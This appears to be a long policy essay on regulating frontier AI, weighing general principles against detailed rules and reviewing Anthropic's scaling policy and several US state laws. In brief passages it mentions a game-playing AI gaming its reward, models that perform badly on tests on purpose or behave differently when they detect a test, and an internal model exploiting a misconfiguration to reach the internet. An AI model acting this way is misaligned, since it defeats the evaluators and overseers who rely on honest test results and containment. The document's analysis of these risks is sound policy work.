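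Another reader compared the promise to pause to a threat of nuclear retaliation, which is meant to prevent an attack even though carrying it out might do no good. This argument is close to Kydland and Prescott's. Karnofsky, however, thinks that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the promise has little effect on those companies and there is less reason to make it binding. But the promise may also influence people other than rivals. One reader wrote that people had based career decisions on Anthropic's promise. Karnofsky answered that such claims probably had some truth but that he had seen few specifics.

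His main reply to the worry about inaction is that outsiders can compare what companies publish. If Anthropic produces a thorough risk report, a rival's thin one will look bad, whatever the two companies' policies require. There is some evidence for this. One reader pointed out that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had publicly criticised Anthropic's tests for whether a model could automate AI research. Comparison can also reward a company for a useful safety measure that no rule-writer had thought of.

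It works less well against a company that wants to mislead. Posner and Vermeule point out that a badly motivated president can imitate the statements of a well-motivated one, and that the public often lacks the information to tell them apart. A company that left out an alarming test result could still publish a long and polished report, and might look safer than a rival that had described its failures.

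Posner and Vermeule suggest that honest leaders take steps that would hurt a dishonest leader more than an honest one. During the Second World War, President Roosevelt put two Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the War and Navy Departments. Both had inside information and could have exposed him if he had strayed too far from the public interest. Similarly, George W. Bush could have promised not to invade Iraq in 2003 unless an independent commission found substantial evidence of weapons of mass destruction. Leaders who take such steps give up some control, so the public has reason to believe them.

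An AI company could do something similar by giving outside reviewers full access and letting them publish their conclusions. Anthropic's policy requires external review only at a very high level of capability, although Karnofsky says the company is trying to start regular reviews sooner. He says the company would have little recourse if a reviewer criticised it unreasonably, because the public would trust the reviewer and much of the evidence would be secret. By Posner and Vermeule's reasoning, a favourable review would be convincing because the company had accepted that risk. Impartial reviewers would also be hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them.

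Karnofsky expects risk reports to be more honest now that an unwelcome finding would not automatically force a pause. One critic replied that the conflict between safety and the company's success remains. The change removes one reason to understate a risk, but others remain because customers, investors and officials may also read the reports. Another reader complained that the discussion had ignored financial conflicts of interest, including Karnofsky's own through his marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. His arguments may still be right, but his account of what happened inside the company needs outside confirmation.

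Even honest reports would show only which company was doing best, and the best might still be unsafe. Readers also wouldn't gain the power to stop a launch. Karnofsky himself says that the pressure on companies depends on how worried people are about AI, and he doesn't think voluntary policies can keep the risks low. "We can't leave this up to the companies," he writes. With enough political support, he would want governments to adopt a system partly inspired by the FDA's, in which developers had to show that the risks were low but could choose how to do so.

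## The case for general principles first and detailed rules later

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues recommended something close to a system in which developers must show that risks are low but may choose how. The law would begin with a broad duty, such as reducing risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Until detailed rules followed, officials would have a good deal of discretion because they would decide whether a developer's methods were good enough.

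### How specific a requirement should be

Schuett and colleagues consider each requirement separately, first asking how specific it can be before the detail does harm. Policymakers should consider whether experts understand the risk, including how it would lead to harm, and whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it. If not, a precise rule may impose costs without making people safer. Detail is more valuable when companies need legal certainty to plan their investments or when their interests conflict with the public's, although close supervision can partly substitute for detail in the second case.

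The detail could come from the legislature, the regulator, or a body that writes voluntary technical standards. Which of them should supply it depends on who has the expertise and information, who can update the text fast enough, and whose interests are closest to the public's. If industry dominates a standards body, for example, a regulator should hand work to it only if the regulator can supervise the result or take the work back.

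The paper applied these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government had listed in 2023. One was an if-then policy of the kind METR proposed. In 2024 experts disagreed widely about which safeguards suited which capabilities, and there were no settled methods for testing models. The companies held most of the expertise and much of the evidence. The paper therefore concluded that no outside body was in a good position to write the thresholds. It recommended that the law require each developer to have such a policy and describe its purpose and main parts, and that regulators then examine what the developers produced.

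For reporting, they reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a regulator could say in detail what developers must report. Governments have a fairly clear idea of what information they need, and many developers already publish "model cards", which describe a model's abilities and limits. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Regulators in other industries have long experience of collecting information from companies.

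Security falls somewhere in between. The right protection for model weights depends on the details of a company's systems, and researchers are unsure which AI-specific attacks will work. But national security agencies know a great deal, some of it classified, about defending against state-backed hackers, and can use that knowledge to help write fairly detailed requirements.

Five of the nine practices fall near the general end of the scale: if-then policies, model testing, safety research, preventing misuse, and controls on training data. The paper describes its framework as a coarse tool and the exact placement of many requirements as uncertain.

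Regulators would have a lot to do under this recommendation. They would need powers to demand information, investigate, and correct a developer's practices. Before each release, they might require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent groups would test models and check the companies' claims, and governments would urgently need to build up their own expertise. This oversight would apply only to frontier developers.

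Requirements don't always become more detailed with time. US nuclear regulators began with specific rules, then started moving towards principles in the 1990s because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. But the military had developed nuclear technology, so the government at first knew more about it than industry did, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

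### Seven assumptions, two years later

Schuett and colleagues set out seven assumptions behind their recommendation and accept that a system with more rules might be better if any of them is wrong.

The case for starting with general principles rested on the assumption that the risks were poorly understood and changing fast. This is now less true of hacking than of other dangers. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Biological risk is still hard to measure, as Anthropic's long stay in the "grey zone" shows. The Carnegie group also expects new problems if AI fully automates AI research.

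The next assumption was that many safety practices were immature, and there has been some progress since. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, compared nine schemes for governing frontier AI, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to assess and reduce risks, and to write and publish a safety framework. Governments therefore have a reasonable idea of what documents a developer should produce. There is less agreement on how to judge a developer's tests and safeguards, and the state bills differ on whether outsiders must check them.

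Two more assumptions were that developers are best placed to invent safety measures, and that their interests differ from the public's. Both still hold. Developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and control access to the models, but they also have strong commercial reasons to release them. Schuett and colleagues say they don't know whether this conflict of interest favours rules or principles. A company that would interpret a principle in its own favour would probably also look for loopholes in a rule. Either approach relies on close oversight, so its success depends heavily on the regulator.

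The case for starting with general principles rested partly on regulators having limited expertise and little access to information, and this has changed more than most of the other conditions. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five developers (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) to evaluate their models before release. But knowledgeable people are still scarce, and the companies compete for them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the California office that receives reports of AI safety incidents, another has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined OpenAI.

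The case assumes that regulators can judge a developer's safety measures more easily than they can write detailed rules, and I expect this assumption to cause the most trouble in practice.

An official who cannot describe adequate protection against biological misuse will struggle to judge whether a developer has achieved it. Officials may also see a weakness and fail to act, as US bank regulators often did with banks already on their watch lists.

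Finally, the case for starting with principles relied on frontier developers being able to cope with uncertainty about what the law demands, because they are few and rich. They can still afford it. With so few companies, regulators can also examine each one, whereas rules save the most effort when many similar cases arise, as the law professor Louis Kaplow argued. Politicians have been less comfortable with uncertainty. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature had already agreed to amend it.

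### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

New York's amendments followed California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier and commissioned expert advice on what to do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it summed up as "trust but verify".

SB 53 applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The statute, reprinted as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework to cover, including cybersecurity, outside assessment and the company's internal use of its models. It leaves most of the content to the developer. For instance, a company must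 describe how it defines and assesses the capability thresholds it uses, but the law doesn't set any.

The duty to comply gives these documents legal force. California's Attorney General can now seek up to $1 million for each violation, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. Lawfare notes that the law formalises what a few developers, such as Anthropic, were already doing, and also covers companies that had done less.

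SB 53 includes some precise rules. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Schuett and colleagues likewise think reporting duties can be specific from the start.

Singer and colleagues defend the approach on the grounds that lawmakers who act too early may lock in policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for later laws while the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices. John Bailey similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

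California has yet to decide how much detail a framework must contain. Singer and colleagues at Carnegie expect such early choices to shape how the state manages risk for years. If officials accept vague frameworks at the start, developers will have little reason to write better ones. Singer and colleagues also want the state to get better at evaluating models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

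New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same kind of framework and transparency report as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But it also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with authority to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York therefore has a direct way to turn general duties into detailed ones. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year to the law's definitions of covered models and developers, but they will take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

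Illinois has gone further on verification. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives time to develop auditing skills. Legislators in California and New York had considered compulsory outside checks and dropped them. Illinois also allows higher penalties for repeat violations, up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

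The EU's system comes closest to the layers that Schuett and colleagues describe. The AI Act sets a general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, turns that duty into more specific commitments, including a safety framework. European standards bodies can later write a formal technical standard, and regulators will presume that a company meeting it complies with the law. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since August 2026. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models than any of the state laws and a wider range of harms, such as large-scale manipulation.

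Lawmakers began with the companies' own frameworks partly because the technology was uncertain and partly because stricter rules were harder to pass. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills CSIS compared kept that requirement.

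### Regulating the company, and using private verifiers

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined OpenAI, has proposed two variations on this approach. The first is in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argues that the law should apply to large AI companies rather than particular models. The law might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research passed a set amount. Training compute, the usual trigger, is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

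Financial and insurance regulators already work this way, because the products they worry about change quickly. An AI regulator could similarly look at conduct that has little to do with any one model, such as how a company protects its secret algorithms or watches for employees who could sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten US firms develop frontier AI, so a regulator could get to know each one well. They leave open how strict the requirements should be. SB 53 already partly takes this approach, since its main duties depend on a company's revenue as well as the size of its models.

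A small company with a dangerous model could escape a law that covered only large companies. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

Ball's other proposal would have private bodies check developers, because he doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would have the government license several of these bodies, which would certify developers that volunteer for oversight and meet a heightened standard of care. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, so the government could see which approach works best.

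Competition could also lead developers to pick the most lenient verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest, because the banks selling mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Ball's scheme includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the government would need enough expertise to notice one. Illinois has a similar problem, since developers there will hire their own auditors. Ball's scheme is also voluntary, so a developer that wasn't worried about lawsuits could stay out.

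### Britain's experience with principles

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) relied heavily on principles in the years before the financial crisis. Its eleven principles told firms, for example, to act with integrity and to have adequate systems for managing risk. The FSA also had many detailed rules, but in 2007 it said it would put more weight on principles and outcomes.

The legal scholar Julia Black described seven paradoxes of this approach in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). Principles are supposed to give firms freedom, but a firm that is unsure what the regulator wants may behave cautiously and copy everyone else. A regulator has to punish violations for its principles to be credible, but if it punishes too many, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. Principles can also build trust between a regulator and an industry, but they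 work well only where trust already exists.

AI developers could respond in the same ways. A company facing penalties under a vague duty may copy a rival's framework because the regulator has accepted it, even if a different safeguard would suit its models better. Such copying would prevent much of the experimentation that Schuett and colleagues hope principles will encourage.

The FSA's problems became public in September 2007, when customers queued to withdraw their savings from the bank Northern Rock. The FSA's internal review found that supervisors had allowed three years between full assessments of the bank and had given it no programme for reducing its risks. In 2009 Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". That year the Turner Review, the FSA's official study of the crisis, described an earlier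 belief that a firm's managers were better placed than regulators to judge its risks. Schuett and colleagues make a similar assumption about AI developers' expertise.

Defenders of principles can reply that poor supervision did more damage than the principles did. Northern Rock satisfied the detailed capital rules of the time, and American regulators often acted late even with fixed triggers. Britain abolished the FSA in 2013, but the new conduct regulator kept the principles and in 2023 added one requiring firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Schuett and colleagues also want much closer supervision than Northern Rock received.

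This is a fair defence of principles, but it means the case for using them in AI depends on supervision that governments have barely begun to build. The FSA had more than 2,000 staff and oversaw an industry that regulators had studied for decades, yet it missed the danger at a bank whose business was mostly ordinary mortgages.

### Enforcing definitions that the companies chose

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments without any systematic way to check whether they keep them. Enforcement has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Newsom himself said that the bill "does a little, not enough."

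Illinois's audits should help check whether companies follow their frameworks, but a company can fully comply with a weak one. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that could help a biology student make a dangerous virus, and another promises to withhold only models that could help someone with no training make one. If both release models that could help the student, only the first has broken its framework. The more cautious company has taken on more legal risk, and its lawyers may advise it to promise less next time.

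A developer can also change its definitions. SB 53 lets a company make a major change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore does little about time inconsistency, because a company whose model reaches a threshold may still be able to raise the threshold, though it has to explain the change publicly. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so giving a false justification would be riskier than admitting to a change of mind.

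Supporters of the gradual approach can answer that legislators would probably have chosen worse definitions if they had written their own in 2024. Published frameworks let officials compare the companies' definitions and apply the best ones to every company, and New York's new office may be able to do this by regulation. Higher penalties may also be needed. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that SB 53 requires to have a framework, and a company could easily decide that an early launch was worth more than the fine.

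## Can rules be written well enough for a technology that changes this fast?

Turning the companies' definitions into rules for everyone is worth the effort only if people use those rules often enough before they go out of date. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that a rule takes a lot of work to write, because someone has to study the problem and settle the answer beforehand. A principle takes little work to write but more work each time someone has to interpret it, so writing a rule is more worthwhile the more often the question comes up.

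Suppose a rule takes 100 units of effort to write and 1 unit each time someone applies it, while a principle takes 10 to write and 6 each time. After n uses, the rule has taken 100 + n units and the principle 10 + 6n. The totals are equal at 18 uses, and after that the rule takes less effort overall.

| Number of uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 40 |
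| 18 | 118 | 118 |
| 40 | 140 | 250 |

If new technology makes the rule obsolete, lawmakers must spend another 100 to replace it, while the principle can stay as it is. Each use of the rule saves 5, so each new version must be used about 20 times to recover the cost of writing it.

Suppose a detailed rule must be used 20 times to justify the work of writing it. If five developers each release three major models a year, a rule about which tests each model must pass would be used 15 times a year, so it would have to stay sound for 16 months. That could be too long, because a test that was hard for one generation of models may be easy for the next. But a rule about which employees may copy a model's weights applies every working day at every developer, so it would justify the work within weeks, even if lawmakers had to rewrite it often. The small number of companies is therefore a reason to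 avoid detailed rules about releases, but not about daily security.

The arithmetic leaves out the law's effect on behaviour, which Kaplow treats separately. A company that can find out cheaply what the law requires is more likely to comply. If a regulator decides what a principle means only after the company has acted, the company may guess wrongly or gamble on a lenient reading. This effect favours rules even when they are rarely applied.

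It also leaves out rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100,000 units of harm. If relying on the rule raised the chance of one by just 1 in 20,000 at each use, the expected harm would be 5 units per use, enough to cancel the rule's advantage. But if officials applying a principle were slightly more likely to let a dangerous model through, a rule could be worth writing even for a single use. When the possible harm is this large, drafting costs matter much less than which approach leads to fewer serious mistakes.

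A field with few companies has another difficulty. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a regulator that watches how companies respond to a general standard, infers their compliance costs, and then sets the requirement. This helps a regulator that starts out knowing little. But large companies can choose their behaviour to influence the requirement, which they can't do when a rule has already fixed it. For example, if the three leading AI developers all spent little on a safeguard, a regulator might conclude that demanding more would be unreasonable.

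### When a measure stops serving its purpose

Most rules rely on something that is easier to measure than the harm they are meant to prevent. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, published by the legal research institute LawAI, Winter and Bullock call it "governance misspecification" when such a measure fails to serve the rule's purpose. They borrowed the idea from AI research. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming this would lead it to finish the race. Instead, it learned to drive in circles, repeatedly collecting the same bonuses while crashing into other boats.

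US export controls on supercomputers went wrong more slowly. The government wanted to stop other countries from using fast computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 it restricted exports of machines that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers on sale abroad soon caught up, so the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. It then raised the limit three times in 2000, to 85,000 million. But by the late 1990s people could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Officials could no longer keep the rule useful by changing the limit, because the speed of a single machine was no longer the right thing to measure. The controls stayed in this form until 2006.

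Compute thresholds for AI could fail in both ways. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations. Schuett and colleagues described such models as more advanced than any that existed at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure in SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

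Winter and Bullock point out that any fixed compute threshold becomes less suitable over time, because computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halved each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and drop below the EU's threshold in 2027.

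Regulators could lower the compute threshold, but compute may also become the wrong measure. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses to fine-tune a model as well as the original training run. But a model can also perform better by using more compute on each answer, which a count of training compute doesn't include. The EU can adjust its rules more easily than California, where any change needs the legislature. The European Commission can amend the threshold and can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk.

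Errors in these thresholds do limited damage as long as the thresholds only decide which developers must test and report. If SB 53 covers a harmless model, its developer has to do some extra paperwork. The same error would do much more harm if the law banned models above the threshold. A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious problem, because there may be no requirement for anyone to examine it.

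Winter and Bullock suggest stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts can interpret the rule accordingly, and regularly reviewing whether it still works. They also want regulators to update rules quickly. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold those instead. The department restricted the modified chips a year later. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around the limit again, she would restrict it the very next day.

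Raimondo's threat gave companies less reason to look for loopholes. But it also meant that chipmakers could no longer rely on the published limit when planning products, because a rule that an official can change overnight gives companies little more certainty than discretion would.

### Volkswagen and the official test

The measure in a rule can also fail because a company deliberately defeats it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that could recognise an official laboratory test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

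The emissions limit was precise, and Volkswagen's cars met it in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found that the cars exceeded it on real roads by driving them with portable measuring equipment. US law also contained a general ban on "defeat devices", so regulators could act against Volkswagen even though no rule specifically covered software that monitored the steering wheel to detect a test.

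A developer could cheat in a similar way by training a model to do badly on the particular questions in a published test of dangerous skills. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, even if nobody intended this. A law that names a test would therefore also need a broad ban on undermining it, and evaluators would need to run some tests that the developer had not seen.

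### Defining recursive self-improvement

Some proposals would pause or ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks what such a ban would prohibit. A company might use a coding agent to improve its training software, or let the agent run experiments and choose the best results. Lorica distinguishes a single limited improvement from a change to the process that generates further improvements, but better training software could be both.

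A narrow ban on automated AI research would be easy to get around. If the law banned AI research "without human involvement", a company could have an employee click a button to approve each step. A ban on any use of AI to develop AI would stop programmers from using ordinary coding tools. Legislators could instead limit the share of research that AI carries out, but companies would then have to count research tasks, and could change the measured share by dividing the work into tasks differently.

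Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, thinks it is more practical to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next one. Someone would still have to decide which evaluations to require and what results are good enough, and Anthropic has had trouble defining even its own thresholds.

Lorica expresses more confidence in concrete rules for the security of training systems. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. An inspector can check whether a training system is connected to the internet without first deciding what counts as self-improvement.

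### Why inspectors disagreed about precise rules

Even a well-written rule does little good if inspectors apply it inconsistently. Few researchers have tested the common expectation that inspectors apply precise rules more consistently than vague principles. Decker's 2018 research paper for the UK government, *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches*, found little systematic evidence on how the two work in practice.

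*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards, such as respecting residents' dignity and providing a "homelike environment". The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and with state rules most inspectors had over a thousand to check. The Braithwaites at first expected the Australian standards to be unreliable, and felt rather embarrassed about them when talking to American regulators.

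To test the Australian standards, an experienced nurse inspected a sample of 50 homes alongside the official team of two or three people. The nurse and the team separately rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, without discussing the standards during the visit. They gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. The reliability coefficient for a home's total score was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

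The American figures look much worse. In a Wisconsin project, state and federal teams inspected the same 20 homes about a month apart, and only 8% of the 437 violations they cited appeared on both teams' lists. In Tennessee, two teams inspected 21 homes a day apart, and the second cited only 25% of the regulations that the first had cited. Agreement was highest in 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts, where both teams visited at the same time and 58% of violations appeared on both lists.

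However, the two countries' figures measure different things. The Australian percentages count standards that both sides thought a home had met, while the American ones count only violations that at least one team cited. Suppose two inspectors check the same 100 rules and each finds ten violations, five of which are the same. They agree about 90 of the 100 rules, but only a third of the 15 violations appear on both lists. Similarly, if the Wisconsin teams had about 500 standards to check in each home, they disagreed about only 4% of them.

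The Braithwaites partly answered this by pointing out that Australian homes often failed. Fewer than half the homes met the requirements on 12 of the 31 standards, and the nurse and the team agreed about failures as often as they agreed about passes. Some evidence also came from the United States, where Wisconsin teams that judged quality of care on just 11 criteria reached an average reliability of 0.78. But in a later sample of 65 homes, scores on this simple measure had very little relation to the number of violations government inspectors found using the full set of regulations.

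The Braithwaites and their colleagues observed 103 inspections in the two countries. American inspectors could not keep hundreds of rules in mind. One said that inspectors used about 10% of their state's rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. Nurses tended to cite nursing violations and pharmacists pharmacy violations. At the end of a visit, the team leader would mark all the remaining rules as met without reading them. One team found such serious problems with the food that it wanted to leave them to a dietician, so it marked every dietary rule as met. The dietician came two weeks later and found a great many violations.

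The long list of rules also gave inspectors more discretion. A single problem might break several rules, and an inspector could cite one that carried serious consequences or one that carried almost none, depending on how hard the home seemed to be trying. Managers learned to satisfy the wording of the rules. If inspectors counted attendance at activities, staff would wheel in sleeping residents.

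Some inspectors ignored a rule for good reasons. One in Chicago noticed a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither could use the toilet, and moving them would have upset them, so the inspector let it go but warned the managers that another inspector might not. Aristotle would probably have approved, but decisions like this made enforcement less consistent.

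Australia's nursing home inspectors worked in teams and had few enough standards that they could discuss the evidence on each one. They had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. Most managers understood what inspectors were looking for, because 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledged that their conclusion might be wrong, because all the studies were small and had flaws. They also warned that consistent ratings can be consistently wrong. Australian inspectors, for example, consistently missed mistakes in giving residents their medicines, while American inspectors, who had to check for them systematically, often found error rates of 10% or more. The study also can't separate the effect of the rules' precision from the effect of their number, because nobody tested whether 31 precise rules might have worked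 as well as the 31 broad ones.

A dangerous skill in an AI model is more like a medication error than an unwelcoming room, because an evaluator who only reads documents and talks to staff will probably miss it. The study therefore gives some support for a short list of broad duties and a few compulsory tests that make evaluators look closely. AI regulators have few companies to inspect, so they could discuss each duty properly. But they may find it harder to reach the agreement among government, industry and consumer groups that Australia had when it wrote its standards.

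### Could machines write and apply the rules?

A long list of rules would be less of a problem if a computer could pick out the one that applied. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that lawmakers would eventually set a goal and leave machines to turn it into "micro-directives", commands for every possible situation. A driver might receive a speed limit for that car, on that road, in that weather. An AI developer might learn whether it could release a particular model to particular customers with the safeguards it had in place. Each instruction would be as clear as a rule and fit the case as well as a principle, so Casey and Niblett thought lawmakers would no longer have to trade clarity against fit.

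In the earlier example, suppose AI cut the cost of writing a rule from 100 to 20. A new version would then pay for itself after four uses instead of 20, so lawmakers could replace it every few months. But AI could also make principles cheaper to apply. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that better legal search and prediction will make it easier to tell how a principle applies, which weakens the main objection to principles. If applying the principle cost 2 instead of 6, each use of the rule would save only 1, and a rule that cost 20 to write would again need to last 20 uses. AI therefore favours rules only if it reduces the cost of writing them by a larger percentage than it reduces the saving from each use.

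Current AI can apply both rules and standards very consistently. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an experiment that other researchers had run with human judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases, and the judges did so in 52%. The judges did somewhat better with rules than with standards, though the difference could have been due to chance. GPT-5 did equally well with both, which fits Law & Liberty's prediction better than Casey and Niblett's.

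Legislatures do not always want judges to be consistent. In an earlier experiment, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o followed precedent in a war crimes case more closely than human judges, who were more likely to favour a sympathetic defendant. Law students had behaved much like GPT-4o. In a passage quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, Posner and Saran call the judges' apparent weakness "actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

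Existing law also determined the right answer in the cases these experiments used, whereas nobody has a comparable answer to whether a new AI model is safe enough to release. There are almost no past catastrophes to learn from, so a machine could turn a poor estimate of the danger into thousands of precise commands that all contain the same mistake.

Developers would also find it hard to plan around micro-directives. A company that starts training a model today wants to know what it must do before releasing the model next year, but the directives might change several times before then. A legislature that wanted to bind itself or a company in advance, for the reasons Kydland and Prescott gave, would have to freeze the directives and accept that some would go out of date.

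In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, the law professor Frank Pasquale urges lawmakers and regulators to be cautious about writing legal duties into software. Frontier AI poses a further problem because the regulated companies make the most capable models. A regulator that used one of these models to write its rules would be relying on a developer's product to set limits on that developer and its competitors.

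## What became of the AI companies' binding commitments

AI companies' record of setting limits on themselves since 2023 is the most direct evidence on whether a developer can bind itself while it competes. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

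### A promise to pause, with an exception

The first version grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. The company would pause if a model was about to reach a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards.

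Anthropic's commitment always had an exception, whose history *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then have to press the US government to act. Anthropic therefore no longer needed an impending disaster to use the exception, only a less careful competitor, which is normal in a race.

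The October 2024 version also turned several rules into principles. The original policy had specified tests in advance, but the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them that way. Staff now had to make a convincing case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic also replaced lists of safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards should achieve. It downgraded one threshold, for a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, to a "checkpoint" that called for further testing.

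Anthropic had found the first version hard to follow exactly. Its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses from the first year. The company finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The delay matters little, but tests without those techniques can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

Critics objected that Anthropic's 2024 policy relied on the personal judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the case for a model was good enough. Anthropic had moved towards the general principles that Schuett and colleagues recommended that year, but without the regulator they thought such principles needed.

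In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections, called its ASL-3 safeguards. They included the weapons filters that Karnofsky credits to the policy, and they are the best example of the policy working as intended.

That same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company said the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users who might get past the filters, and hardly at all from the few employees capable of theft. Karnofsky also thought that protecting against such insiders was unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be sound, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it was about to apply, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether the first reason alone would have been enough.

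### What version 3.0 changed

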